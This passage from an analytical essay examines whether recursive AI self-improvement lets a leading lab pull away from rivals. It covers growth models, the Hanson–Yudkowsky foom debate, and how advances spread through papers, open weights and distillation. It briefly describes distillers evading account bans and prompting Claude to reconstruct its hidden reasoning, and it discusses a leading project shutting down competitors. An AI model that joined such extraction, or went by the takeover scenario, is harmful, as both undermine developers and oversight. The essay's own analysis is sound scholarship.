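Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of today's self-improvement loop, in which people still do much of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. For progress to accelerate without more staff or compute, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think the figure has been rising. AI does seem to be speeding up research already. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR, an AI evaluation group, estimates Anthropic recently made two years' worth of progress in one.

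This doesn't contradict Eth and Davidson, who ask what happens once AI does all the research. A loop that is too weak while AI does part of the work could become strong enough once AI does all of it.

A lead can also last when the loop is weak. The ratio in the table's first row falls towards 1 because the table holds k constant, but real projects keep buying chips. With r below 1 and rapidly growing compute, capability can grow exponentially for years. A follower with as many chips as the leader on the same day still closes the gap, but if its stock of chips is also four months behind, the ratio stays roughly constant.

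Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for a lead to open and then close. Suppose the compute needed for training is the sum of two steps, and AI can reduce only the first. Progress surges as the first step needs less compute, then stalls when nearly all the compute goes to the second. The leader stalls first, and the follower catches up before stalling at the same point. A project may also advance quickly in AI research and other tasks whose results are easy to check, but gain little elsewhere. Its lead in algorithms would then be larger than its lead in business or war.

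### A limit on how fast the loop can turn

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but a laboratory has to finish one model before that model can help build the next. Ord's main result is that capability can become infinite by a certain date only if the generation time, the length of one turn of the loop, shrinks with every turn and approaches zero quickly enough for infinitely many turns to fit in before that date. For example, if the first turn takes two years and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into four years.

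Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a new training method takes months to develop and a new kind of chip-making machine takes decades. If the generation time has a minimum, there is no singularity, however much each generation adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and Ord considers this the default form for explosive growth.

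A minimum generation time does not by itself stop the lead from widening. Suppose each generation takes four months, so the follower is exactly one generation behind, and each generation adds A² to capability A, the step-by-step version of r = 2. The leader's capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and the ratio of its capability to the follower's goes from 2 to 3, 7 and 43. This ratio grows without limit even though there is no singularity.

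The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's does level off if each turn multiplies capability by a fixed amount, and its size then depends on how many turns fit into the lag. If each turn doubles capability, a four-month lead makes the leader 2.5 times as capable as the follower when turns take three months, and 16 times as capable when they take one. If turns took a week, the ratio would be about 170,000, though Ord doubts that the fastest kinds of improvement could continue for long on their own.

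Training time is the most obvious limit on how short each round of improvement can get. Eth and Davidson suggest that laboratories could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. The lead would widen until runs stopped getting shorter. Ord expects that to happen at some point, but neither side has evidence about how short runs could get.

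Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar limit in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* using a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic. This number is the boost that better AI gives to research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If it is above 1, a small gain in capability grows from one development cycle to the next. Extra compute speeds up research but doesn't change the number, and even with unlimited compute, a small gain cannot be multiplied by more than this number in each cycle. If the number is 1.5, a 10% lead could grow to at most about 15% after one cycle.

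In Burtsev's simulations, how much a four-month lag matters depends on the strength of feedback. With the strongest feedback he tries, AI goes from human-level to superhuman research ability in 0.45 years, and a four-month lag is about three quarters of that time. With feedback only just strong enough to amplify itself, the transition takes almost 12 years, and the same lag is about 3% of it. Burtsev chose the capability thresholds and feedback strengths for illustration, so the simulations don't show which case is more likely.

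Ord sketches an intelligence explosion in several phases, and each affects a lead differently. At first, people set the pace and growth is exponential. If capability doubles every six months, a leader four months ahead is 1.59 times as capable as the follower. AI then shortens each round of improvement, so growth speeds up and the ratio rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but faster, and with a one-month doubling time the ratio would be 16. Finally, capability levels off as it nears some ceiling, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do. The follower reaches the same ceiling four months later, and the ratio returns to 1.

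So the leader's advantage could be very large for a limited time. The ceiling on self-improvement may not be permanent, because a new architecture or theory could raise it. Burtsev expects that such a discovery could set off a separate burst of self-improvement, and whichever project made the discovery would have a new lead.

### When the follower has more chips

The comparison so far assumes that the two projects have the same resources at each stage. In Ord's formula, compute (C) is part of k, which equals d × C^p, so extra chips speed a project up but don't change r. Whether extra chips let a follower overtake the leader depends on r.

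If r is below 1, a follower with a lasting compute advantage will always eventually overtake the leader. If r is 0.5 and the follower's k is twice the leader's, the follower eventually becomes about four times as capable as the former leader.

If r = 1, a follower with more chips also overtakes the leader, but it may take a long time. Suppose that, in the pair where the leader is 1.59 times ahead and doubles every six months, the follower has twice as many chips. If AI researchers never duplicate each other's work, the follower doubles every three months and catches up after four months. If duplication is heavy and p is only 0.5, catching up takes almost ten months. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. If he's right, a follower can't make up for weaker AI just by running more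 of it.

If r is above 1, extra chips may not be enough for the follower to catch up. Each project has its own singularity date, and the follower overtakes only if its date comes first. In the example with r = 2, the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.75. If the follower has 50% more chips from the start, it catches up after eight months, when both have reached 3. If it gets those chips only after six months, when the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.67, it never catches up, because by then it would need more than 67% extra.

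The required advantage is smaller if ideas get harder to find. The follower has to have more than R^(1−1/s) times the leader's compute, where R is the leader's advantage in capability:

| Leader's advantage in capability | s = 1.4 | s = 2 | s = 4 | Ideas never get harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 times | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| 1.67 times | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 5 times | 1.58 | 2.24 | 3.34 | 5 |

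The follower can still find easy ideas that the leader has already used up. With s = 1.4, Epoch AI's figure for image recognition, a follower five times behind needs only about 58% more compute than the leader to overtake it eventually. An early start therefore protects the leader much less than the r = 2 example suggests, at least against a rival that can keep a large advantage in chips.

The follower's extra chips also help it before it catches up, because the number of AI researchers it can run depends on compute as well as efficiency. A project with half the leader's efficiency and twice its chips can run as many AI researchers as the leader.

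The leader's better AI may bring in more revenue, which it can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and note that it already operates within AI companies. If revenue closely tracks capability, a follower that starts with more compute may lose that advantage before it can overtake the leader. The leader could also use its temporary lead to stop the follower from ever catching up, a possibility the model's equations leave out.

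### The case that returns diminish too fast

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could sustain this kind of growth for long. He thinks the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people is extraordinary enough to need very strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

Ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from whoever works on them.

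A single bottleneck can also slow the whole process. If nine tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole runs only ten times faster. Factories, energy and the size of atoms all restrict what chips can do. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

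The last of these is weaker than it looks for chess and Go, because the evidence uses Elo ratings. A straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning, as Ord's point about scales shows. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning are such a measure for games, though not for weather forecasts.

The evidence about chips is also inconclusive. Research productivity fell, yet Davidson has estimated that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or five times for recent AI chips. He and Eth think these figures may be somewhat too high, because factories also improved through practice and scale. Still, ideas can get much harder to find while s stays well above 1. A lead depends on whether difficulty rises faster than the AI workforce, which can't be determined from falling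 productivity alone.

Thorstad is more persuasive about how long rapid growth could last. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He cited Alan Turing, whose greater intelligence than an average person's led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, is weak evidence of the returns after many rounds of improvement. He makes a similar reply to Bostrom, who suggested AI might improve rapidly by reading more or running on better hardware. Thorstad finds both plausible but sees no reason why either should lead all the way to superintelligence.

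If Thorstad is right, r eventually falls below 1 and a follower with equal resources catches up. But he accepts that early research often has constant or increasing returns. A project could get five times ahead of a rival during such a stage without AI ever becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His argument is therefore stronger against a singularity than against a large temporary lead.

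A blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, includes an even more pessimistic assumption. If designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, the rate of progress might grow only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence would then grow barely faster than linearly, and a four-month lead would matter less every year. The author finds this very plausible but offers no measurement of machine design.

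In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam expects progress to be very rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, but he calculates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures of 9% and 15% imply that the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. The answer therefore depends heavily on the inputs. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam also says that he could be wrong, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

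The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about an explosion and doubts that it matters much in practice, since he expects AI to look godlike by 2040 either way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), finds several of the objections compelling but still expects superintelligence by 2030. Neither forecast settles whether the leader's advantage will grow, because steady exponential growth could produce superintelligence by 2030 and leave the leader with the same proportional lead it has now.

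If Naam is right about the loop, the leader can't rely on self-improvement to pull away. It would have to keep its lead by spending more, hiring better people and building more data centres. That might still leave very few projects at the frontier. Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but won't cause a fast takeoff. He still sees two or three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

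## Whether improvements stay with the project that makes them

The growth equations assume that projects don't learn from each other, so the follower has to discover for itself everything the leader already knows. If the leader's discoveries reached its rivals within days, no project would get far ahead, even if each improvement greatly sped up the next.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether improvements stay with the project that makes them. The book collects the blog posts in which they answered each other in late 2008, a live debate from 2011 and some later pieces. "Foom" was their name for a burst of self-improvement, lasting hours or weeks, that leaves one AI far more intelligent than anything else in the world. Yudkowsky said that most critics objected to the speed of this scenario, whereas Hanson objected to the idea that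 it would happen in one place.

Hanson himself expected very fast growth. In 2008 he thought the next big change could cut the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to him, quotes a later version of the forecast, in which a transition of about a decade leads to doubling every few months or faster. But Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put Yudkowsky's estimate at over 10%.

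Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Hanson listed several conditions. The gap is wider if earlier wins help a competitor win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It is narrower if competitors copy each other, share standards or need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. They disagreed about how strong each condition would be for AI.

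### Hanson's case for growth that spreads

Hanson argues from history that growth driven by AI should spread to many groups. He says that when farming and industry sped up growth, the gains reached many groups, mainly because methods leaked from one to another, and that information leaks more easily now, partly because people share more standards. In a later restatement that begins *While I've written on this many times before*, he says that large parts of the world "exploded together" in the earlier transitions. He accepts that the record isn't uniform, since the form of life we descend from seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth.

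In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky replies that the country with the most knowledge doesn't pull further and further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Genes didn't cross from early humans to chimpanzees this way, so humans kept every improvement and the gap widened. The historical argument therefore works only if an AI's gains spread to others as farming methods did, and Yudkowsky thinks they would stay with the AI that made them, as genes stayed with humans. On the chimpanzee case, Hanson thinks humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which needs only a modest difference in brains.

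Hanson also argues that most useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools, so a team that works alone will fall behind. He imagines a company called UberTool that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better ones, until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knows is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. The ideas changed computing everywhere, but they hadn't made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools.

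Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart failed because too little of what he made helped him make more, since a better mouse doesn't make its inventor smarter. Yudkowsky also expected a few deep insights to matter far more than Hanson did, and guessed that about ten separated the AI of the time from human-level AI. Hanson accepted that large insights exist, but thought small ones accounted for most progress. As evidence, he says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that academic progress isn't "lumpy" in any field when measured by citations. This is weak support, because citation counts don't measure how much a method improves a machine.

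The argument from content starts from the claim that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If an AI needs far more knowledge than any one project can produce, projects that pool their knowledge should beat those that start from scratch. Hanson therefore admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team typed in common-sense facts. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. You can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", he said, but it still doesn't know that Paris is the capital of France. He expected a well-designed AI to learn most of its content from data.

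Even if Hanson is right about content, his conclusion also requires that projects share their improvements. A company can copy what the world has written and share nothing in return, so its AI would depend on everyone's knowledge while the company kept the gains.

Hanson's last argument is about trade. People in rich countries are rich because they specialise and buy almost everything from others, and he thinks futurists often forget this when they imagine self-sufficient space colonies, factories or AIs. A small isolated group may become more capable over time, but so do groups that trade, and they remain far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that computers are an exception, because a typical computer in 2008 did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised machines, even though sending information is extremely cheap. This example is now out of date, since people use laptops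 to send their hardest questions to data centres full of specialised chips. But the company that owns the data centre can sell answers without sharing the model that produces them, so trade in AI services doesn't guarantee that improvements spread.

### What a local explosion would require

Hanson described the opposing scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016), in a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). A small team with a tiny share of the world's resources would have to find a big innovation in the architecture of its AI that quickly leads to several others, and keep them all secret for long enough. Together, these innovations would have to make the AI better than the rest of the world combined, including every other AI, at innovating, stealing resources, or some mixture of the two. The AI would then have to outgrow the whole world economy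 within days to months. Hanson compares this scenario to the plot of a comic book about a supervillain.

Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt it, including that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference in 60 years of AI research, that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. He also denies that intelligence is vastly more productive in research than in other work. One reader complained that Hanson's sources support much weaker claims than the ones he flatly asserts, and Muehlhauser, who considers Hanson among the best-informed critics of the idea, agreed.

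*I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* quotes Hanson's later point that such an AI would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems. The post's writer takes him to mean problems like those of large firms. Yudkowsky had already argued that people in a firm quarrel because evolution gave them separate interests. Insect colonies and the neurons of a single brain don't have this problem.

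The requirements aren't independent, so their probabilities shouldn't simply be multiplied together. A large enough first innovation would make the later steps much easier. The passage also covers only a small team that starts with almost nothing. A company that already has a large share of the world's AI chips could keep its gains to itself without a secret laboratory or a lone genius, so Hanson's doubts about the small team don't fully apply to it.

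### Yudkowsky's case for growth that stays put

Yudkowsky distinguishes whatever does the improving from the things it improves. Natural selection produced the human brain, and the brain produced farming, science and computers, but none of those inventions has redesigned the brain. An AI that understood its own design could use each gain to improve the system that makes the next one. He concludes that the gains would compound inside the AI, faster than any in human history.

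Hanson called this a new and untested theory, and preferred ideas that economists had already applied to many cases. He also saw no reason why an AI should benefit more from past successes than a human team with good tools. Yudkowsky then asked how anyone could have predicted the arrival of humans using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do it. Neither point settles the matter, because requiring past testing can lead people to miss something new, but dropping that requirement lets in almost any theory.

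Another argument is that improvements will stay with the system that made them if they don't fit any other. AI researchers in 2008 used so many different designs that hardly anyone transferred learned content from one system to another. Even two AIs with identical code would form their own internal concepts after seeing their first apple, and neither could directly read the other's. Yudkowsky made an exception for closely related AIs that a developer had designed to exchange what they learned. He also thought very sophisticated AIs might overcome the barrier, but expected a takeoff to have begun by then.

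Hanson answered that new technologies usually start in a confusing variety of forms and then converge. Inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes before most of them settled on the designs that now look obvious. Once a standard takes hold, those who ignore it tend to lose. By 2013 Yudkowsky had come to agree in part. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and he said this had moved him significantly towards taking a distributed intelligence explosion seriously.

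Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that a small edge can carry one AI past a threshold. In Enrico Fermi's nuclear pile in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. With an average of 0.9994, it would have died away. Two AIs could likewise be almost equally good at research but fall on opposite sides of the point where self-improvement sustains itself. He thought a sudden supply of computing power might push a slowly improving AI over that point. In Burtsev's model it could not, because extra compute speeds up research without changing the strength of feedback.

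The first project to reach self-sustaining improvement could still lose its lead. Because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late, Fermi's nuclear chain reaction grew slowly enough that he could watch it for 28 minutes before shutting it down. If the multiplication factor from prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, if an AI barely sustains its own improvement and needs months for each round, its rivals would have time to cross the same threshold.

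Hanson replies that developers would see the danger and prepare for it. They could buy shares in each other's projects, so that nobody lost everything if a rival succeeded first. Insurers who had to pay for any harm would demand tests, and leaks would keep the leading projects close together. These protections need time to work, so they would do little against an AI that went from unnoticed to unstoppable in a few weeks.

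Yudkowsky favors the local scenario mainly because he expects an AI to benefit quickly from its improvements. In his most extreme example, which he doesn't find plausible, a simple trick produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. No rival is likely to find it in the same five seconds, and the discoverer would gain nothing by selling it. By the same reasoning, slower gains would give rivals longer to catch up and make selling more attractive. A novelist like Stephen King, for example, earns far more by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of people than by keeping the only copy.

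He also described a case in which capability rises steeply near the end, and a project with a seven-day lead might be able to shut down or restrict its nearest competitor before the week is over. In the opposite case, by the time any project has solved 90% of an important problem, another has already solved 88% of it. He thought the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide, for instance if a well-funded project attracted the best researchers and got clearly ahead.

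### The same premises after deep learning

Since 2012, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, has displaced most of the designs that Yudkowsky saw at conferences. Developers have largely settled on one type of network, the transformer, published in 2017. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that scores the two men's predictions about 15 years after their debate, points out that a better transformer helps with speech, language and images. Hanson was right that designs would converge and that methods would then spread more easily.

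What a model has learned is harder to transfer between projects. Developers can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their parameters, which the essay counts as a point in Hanson's favor. Readers objected that for language models this works only if both networks had the same starting point and shared the early part of their training. Rival companies' models normally don't meet those conditions. Learning is therefore easiest to share between versions of the same model, which is close to the exception Yudkowsky allowed. A developer can also train one model on another's outputs, as hobbyists did when they used GPT-4 to improve versions of Meta's LLaMA. This passes on some abilities without giving access to the original model.

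Secrecy has increased too. One of the essay's readers says that everyone knows roughly what a transformer is, but outsiders don't know how GPT-4 works. A laboratory can therefore use a common design and still keep its latest improvements private. This fits neither Hanson's expectation of shared standards nor Yudkowsky's expectation of incompatible designs.

Human content has mattered a great deal. Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, and Google's paper on PaLM 2 lists more authors for data than for architecture. But AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, reached a superhuman level at Go in days without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that centuries of human skill mattered little. Hanson thought it showed very little, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without human content. AlphaStar, which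 played the much messier game of StarCraft with hidden information, did start from human examples. Developers of general models now train them on human text and then have them practise on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The results of that practice belong to the developer, although the text still comes from everyone.

Yudkowsky did better on generality. He argued that an AI able to do biology research at a human level could also learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can probably make light bulbs. Gwern, in *scaling hypothesis revisited*, describes elaborate systems with a dozen components that nobody mentioned again once large general models did better. Research on changing the style of a text nearly disappeared as a separate field. Yudkowsky later said that events had gone further in his direction than he had argued, because simple designs generalised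 so widely. But rivals can easily copy a simple method that works everywhere, so this doesn't show that he was right to expect self-improving AI to emerge in one place.

Hanson's view of architecture has shifted a little. In *Foom Update* (2022), he accepts that it substantially affects performance, though not obviously more than in most earlier AI systems. He still sees little resemblance between how developers are building advanced AI and the scenario in which an AI takes off by examining and rewriting itself.

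Large firms were also more important than Yudkowsky expected. He had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind of roughly human ability with the right software. But AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the boom in 2012, combined known methods with graphics chips that made a much bigger network practical. Developers kept spending more after that. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the futurist J. Storrs Hall describes a financial counterpart to the physicist's pile. Once AI begins to work, he says, money and talented people pour in, and their results attract still more. This feedback affects the whole field, because investors who see one firm succeed become more willing to fund its rivals.

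### Who predicted better

The essay takes its predictions from the book and asks whose readers the following years would have surprised more:

| Question | Hanson's view | Yudkowsky's view | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulations? | Probably emulations | Probably AI | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can developers easily move learned content between AIs? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
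| Do one project's improvements help others? | Yes | Not much | Hanson |
| Does progress depend heavily on computing power? | Yes | Algorithms matter far more | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human content? | Yes, a great deal | Much less with the right design | Unclear |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | No, mostly small ones | Yes | Depends on the reading |

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a small advantage overall, though its author says other weightings could produce a draw or a much larger win for Hanson. Three of the clearer verdicts favour him and two favour Yudkowsky, a very small sample. The author also skimmed parts of the 700-page book and had to turn loose arguments into predictions.

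Several readers would have scored it differently. Some sided with Yudkowsky on the question about learned content, because companies usually train each new language model from scratch. One thought the question about sharing improvements confused better ways of training models, which spread, with better ways of solving problems that a particular model has learned, which may not. Another would have postponed most of the verdicts until AI was closer to an intelligence explosion. That reader would so far credit Yudkowsky only with expecting earlier AI and more general designs, and Hanson only with expecting huge investment and large projects that sell their products to the world.

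Readers disputed the verdict on computing power the most. Some argued that in 2008, the paper describing the transformer would have been more useful than a shipment of modern chips. Figures in the discussion support Hanson for the early years. Between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44, or about 1.6-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold, or over threefold a year.

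The balance between algorithms and hardware looks different in 2026. In most of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, algorithmic efficiency grows about as fast as the laboratories' stock of chips, or faster. These estimates use different measures from the earlier ones, and a critic in the earlier discussion objected that matching AlexNet was too narrow a test. The change still somewhat supports Yudkowsky's position, but laboratories need many chips to find the better algorithms.

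Hanson's position on timing also looks weaker than it did. He told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the AI boom looked like earlier ones. AI now writes research code and runs experiments at several laboratories, whereas nobody has emulated a human brain.

Self-improvement has begun in several large companies at once, with similar methods and thousands of people still involved. This is closer to what Hanson expected than to a single AI that rewrites itself in a basement. But each of the leading companies has its own general model and keeps its newest version to itself, whereas Hanson had in mind an economy in which many specialised AIs trade skills and no single one does most of the work.

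Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a local explosion remains untested. He thought gains would compound inside an AI once it could do AI research for itself. People still do much of that work today, so the feedback loop is probably too weak for gains to compound this way. The spread of the transformer shows how methods spread when people did most of the research and published much of it. If AI starts to make most of the discoveries inside a company, rivals may not be able to learn about them by reading papers or hiring the company's researchers.

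## How advances pass from one project to another

Rivals can benefit from a company's advances even if it publishes no research and its researchers never leave. They can download a model the company has released, train their own model on answers they buy from the company's model, or steal the model. Published research and departing researchers can pass on a method, which a rival still needs chips and time to use. The other channels pass on a trained model, or some of its abilities, without showing how the company produced it.

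### Papers and people

A paper passes on a method and the knowledge that it works, which saves a rival from trying many ideas that don't. For example, OpenAI released its first GPT model a year after Google researchers published the transformer it was based on. A rival can read a paper in an afternoon, but then has to fill in what the paper leaves out and run its own experiments.

The saving should matter most to companies with few chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If such companies can learn what works from the leaders, they should need fewer experiments and put more of their research compute into final training runs. Epoch AI checked this against figures that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed as they prepared to go public. MiniMax put a relatively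 high share into final runs, but Z.ai did not. Final runs took less than half of the research compute at both companies and at a third company in the comparison. Epoch AI calls the evidence on catching up inconclusive, though it suggests that followers still have to run many experiments.

Researchers who change jobs take knowledge that papers rarely contain, such as which experiments failed or what made a large training run unstable. They can use it in their first week. But each knows only part of the process, and the new employer may lack the chips to use what they know. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and released the first Claude model in March 2023, so even an experienced team needed about two years to build a company and a competing product.

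tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, count researchers who return to China among the ways that Chinese developers benefit from American work. How much these researchers contribute is hard to measure, because nobody can log what a person remembers. This channel may also weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because a departing employee can explain only what the staff understand.

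### Released models

A developer that releases an open-weight model lets anyone, including rivals, download the result of a training run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download at a gigabit per second. A rival can then run the model, study it and train it further. The download doesn't include the training data or training code, although some developers publish parts of these too.

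The main delay comes before the release. Developers choose when to publish their models and usually keep their strongest ones closed, so the models rivals can download trail the strongest ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models in early 2026 at four months.

One release can help many projects. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* relays the opinion that China's leading laboratories keep catching up because DeepSeek releases a base model close to the frontier and the others close the remaining gap through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. This is second-hand opinion, but it is plausible that one company pays for the most expensive step and several others build on it.

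Advances also pass from China to the United States. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. A Western laboratory used Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to help train its own model, Inkling. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes such training as the last of three steps. Chinese developers allegedly extract abilities from American models without permission, they release open-weight models of their own, and Western developers then lawfully learn from those models.

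### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In its original technical form, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that rivals can't do this with a model they reach only through a paid online service, because the service doesn't reveal those probabilities. They train on the text of its answers instead. Developers can get the probabilities from an open-weight teacher, and Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today* that open models may be easier to distil. The best open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, which makes it hard to tell where a student's abilities came from.

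A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive to a company with few chips because it pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it many times. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project from November 2024, two months after OpenAI released the first version of o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model.

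How much the student learns depends on how much of the teacher's reasoning it sees. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with a small open-weight model from Meta as the student. On school-level word problems, the student scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on worked reasoning from three commercial models. Some of this jump may come from learning the expected answer format, since even a small model that scores below 1% probably isn't failing at arithmetic alone. On harder competition problems, the student improved from 1% to 11% with questions and answers alone, and to only between 12% and 16% with worked reasoning.

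Training on summaries of the reasoning improved the student model less than training on the full text, but still helped. A developer can therefore weaken distillation by showing customers only a summary, though distillers look for ways around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek asking Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a completed answer.

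Distillation also has diminishing returns. *ReAD* (2026) found that further distillation of one skill improved that skill less and less and increasingly harmed others. A rival therefore can't cheaply turn many coding answers into a copy of the whole model.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer whose company, Zyphra, distils other models, argues that the copied data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the larger gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This is a good reason to doubt that copying explains everything, but the model being copied can help with the later stage too. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers collect tens of thousands of tasks to practise on.

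Distillers can start collecting data almost as soon as a model goes on sale. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax distilling Claude while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so distillers buy access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and blocking an account achieves little when another replaces it.

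### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, about 640,000 a day, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The American policy group SCSP collects these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* and cautions that they are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

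In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, took up the complaint. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

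Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but it can't have used them for the original R1, which did most to convince people that China was catching up.

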